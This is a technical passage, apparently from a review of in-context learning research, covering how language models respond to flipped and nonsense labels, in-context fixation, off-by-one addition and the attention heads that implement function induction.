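Consistently wrong labels are a harder test than random ones, because they demonstrate a definite rule that contradicts what the words mean. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, flipped labels this way for eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Where there were three labels, each replaced the next. The table gives the share of answers from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that matched the true label.

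| Task | No demonstrations | 8 correct demonstrations | 8 flipped demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

The film reviews have only two labels, so any answer that doesn't match the true label matches the flipped one. The model followed the demonstrated rule on a little over half of the reviews. The labels did affect its answers, contrary to what the early random-label results might suggest, but it did not fully adopt the new rule. The flipped demonstrations even helped on the question pairs, where the model did badly without demonstrations.

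Both accounts are consistent with this halfway result. A model that weighed "label the sentiment" against "label the opposite" could give each about half of its probability. A fitted classifier whose weight on positive sentiment moved from 1 towards −1 would pass through 0, where it has no preference. Under both accounts, more flipped examples should complete the change, and the results trend that way. One flipped example lowered scores on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40. The prompt also contained an ordinary instruction to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG", which worked against the flipped examples.

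Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts with a few examples cannot override what labels mean to models of this size. Other results suggest that the limit depends on the number of examples and on the task. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model learned flipped labels for financial news, but it needed substantially more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including Mamba models, learned flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. Mamba models replace attention with a running summary of the text, so they must be able to pick up a new mapping without attention heads, and therefore without function-vector heads. Models with attention still gained the most from extra examples.

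Newer models can also follow the labels too closely. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Qwen 3 8B preferred "dog" to "cat" on 86% of such queries when the labels were a mixture of "cat" and "dog", but on none when all eight were "cat". The other five models fell to between 0% and 12%, but some were barely above 50% with mixed labels.

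Answering "cat" every time is reasonable after eight examples of "cat", and both imaginary models would do the same if they could represent a constant function. Liu's second test, which is more informative, used nonsense labels drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models placed 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence against the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, arguing that a Bayesian learner can learn nothing about the task from varied nonsense. But the learner can learn which words count as answers, and one that had met tasks with unusual labels would use that information.

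Liu also looked for the cause inside Pythia 1B. Replacing the attention outputs of three of its 16 layers with those from a prompt with mixed labels raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% from the mixed prompt itself. But both prompts contained the same query, so the patch may have supplied the answer "dog" rather than a representation of the task.

### Off-by-one addition

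Changing labels leaves the underlying task familiar, since the model can still tell a good review from a bad one. Off-by-one addition (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=7) changes the function itself to one that probably appears rarely or never in pretraining text. A model that picked the nearest function it already knew would use ordinary addition and answer 6 for 3+3.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, all six models tested did better than that. The numbers ranged up to 999, and no correct answer appeared earlier in the prompt, so copying could not help. In every model, accuracy rose with the number of examples. Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B were nearly perfect with eight examples.

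The researchers traced the process in Gemma 2 9B and propose the following steps:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=3", the model has already drafted the ordinary answer, 2.
2. At the "3" that follows, one group of heads looks back at the "=" and registers that the answer differs from the draft.
3. At the last "=", a second group, the function-induction heads, collects this signal from the earlier answers and writes "+1".
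4. Heads in the last two layers combine "+1" with the drafted sum, 6, to produce 7.

To test the second group, they replaced the outputs of six of its heads with the outputs those heads gave on a prompt showing ordinary addition. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

This result comes closer to error correction than any of the earlier ones from language models. The difference between the drafted answer and the demonstrated one is the error of the model's current function. As with the "add k" rule in Llama 3, averaging the evidence and taking a gradient step amount to the same calculation. The experiments show which heads matter and how they connect, but it is still a hypothesis that the first group records a mismatch. Those heads might instead signal "+1" as a function they recognise,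 which would be retrieval.

Disabling the same six heads also reduced accuracy on four related tasks: adding two to every sum, moving the answer to a multiple-choice question one letter along, shifting letters through the alphabet, and adding in base 8. The model therefore has a general way of adjusting an answer it has already worked out. This method has limits in base-8 addition, where the ordinary sum needs changing only if the last digits add up to eight or more. There were 100 prompts for each case, each with 32 examples.

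| Case | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary sum is right | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93% |
| Both digits change | 13 + 35 = 50, not 48 | 16% |
| Only the last digit changes | 25 + 16 = 43, not 41 | 14% |

Gemma 2 9B usually gave the base-10 sum whether or not it was right. It could apply a fixed adjustment but mostly failed to work out when one was needed. The researchers warn that accuracy alone can hide this failure, because many sums are written the same way in base 8 and base 10.

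### New functions or new combinations

Gemma 2 already knew how to add and how to count up by one. From the demonstrations it had to learn to do one after the other, and how much to adjust the sum. Its success on off-by-one addition is therefore good evidence against a list model that stores every task whole, but a model that could chain the functions on its list would also succeed. The base-8 results favour chaining, since the model did well when one known step followed another and badly when it had to discover a condition. They are not decisive, because a model that fitted a single offset would also miss the condition.

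Tests with arbitrary labels also leave it unclear whether a model has learned a new function, because it can sort reviews by sentiment as usual and then rename the classes. Showing that it had learned more would require a task with no short description in terms of functions the model already has. Regression with random weights comes closest, and a language model can improve at it with examples, as Llama 3.1 8B did with 30 demonstrations in the experiment by Kwon and colleagues.

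Whether a vector can carry an unfamiliar task varies from case to case, but there is evidence that one can for off-by-one addition. The researchers gave the model a prompt that only repeats numbers, such as "2=2, 3=", and added the combined outputs of nine heads. This shifted the model's preference from 3 to 4, with corresponding shifts for the other digits. The signal therefore works without off-by-one examples or addition in the prompt, much like a function vector. However, Todd and colleagues' search would not have found it. In Llama 2 7B, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while Todd and colleagues' heads are all before layer 20. The late position makes sense because the model has to compute the sum before adjusting it.

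Krishna Kumar, like Pan and colleagues, measured only the models' answers, so these experiments do not show whether a vector could carry arbitrary or flipped labels. In Kwon and colleagues' regression test, the task vector conveyed almost nothing, and one conveyed only a small part of Zheng and colleagues' string-length rule. Vectors may work better for "+1" because any single example of off-by-one addition reveals the adjustment, whereas locating a boundary or determining six regression weights takes several examples.
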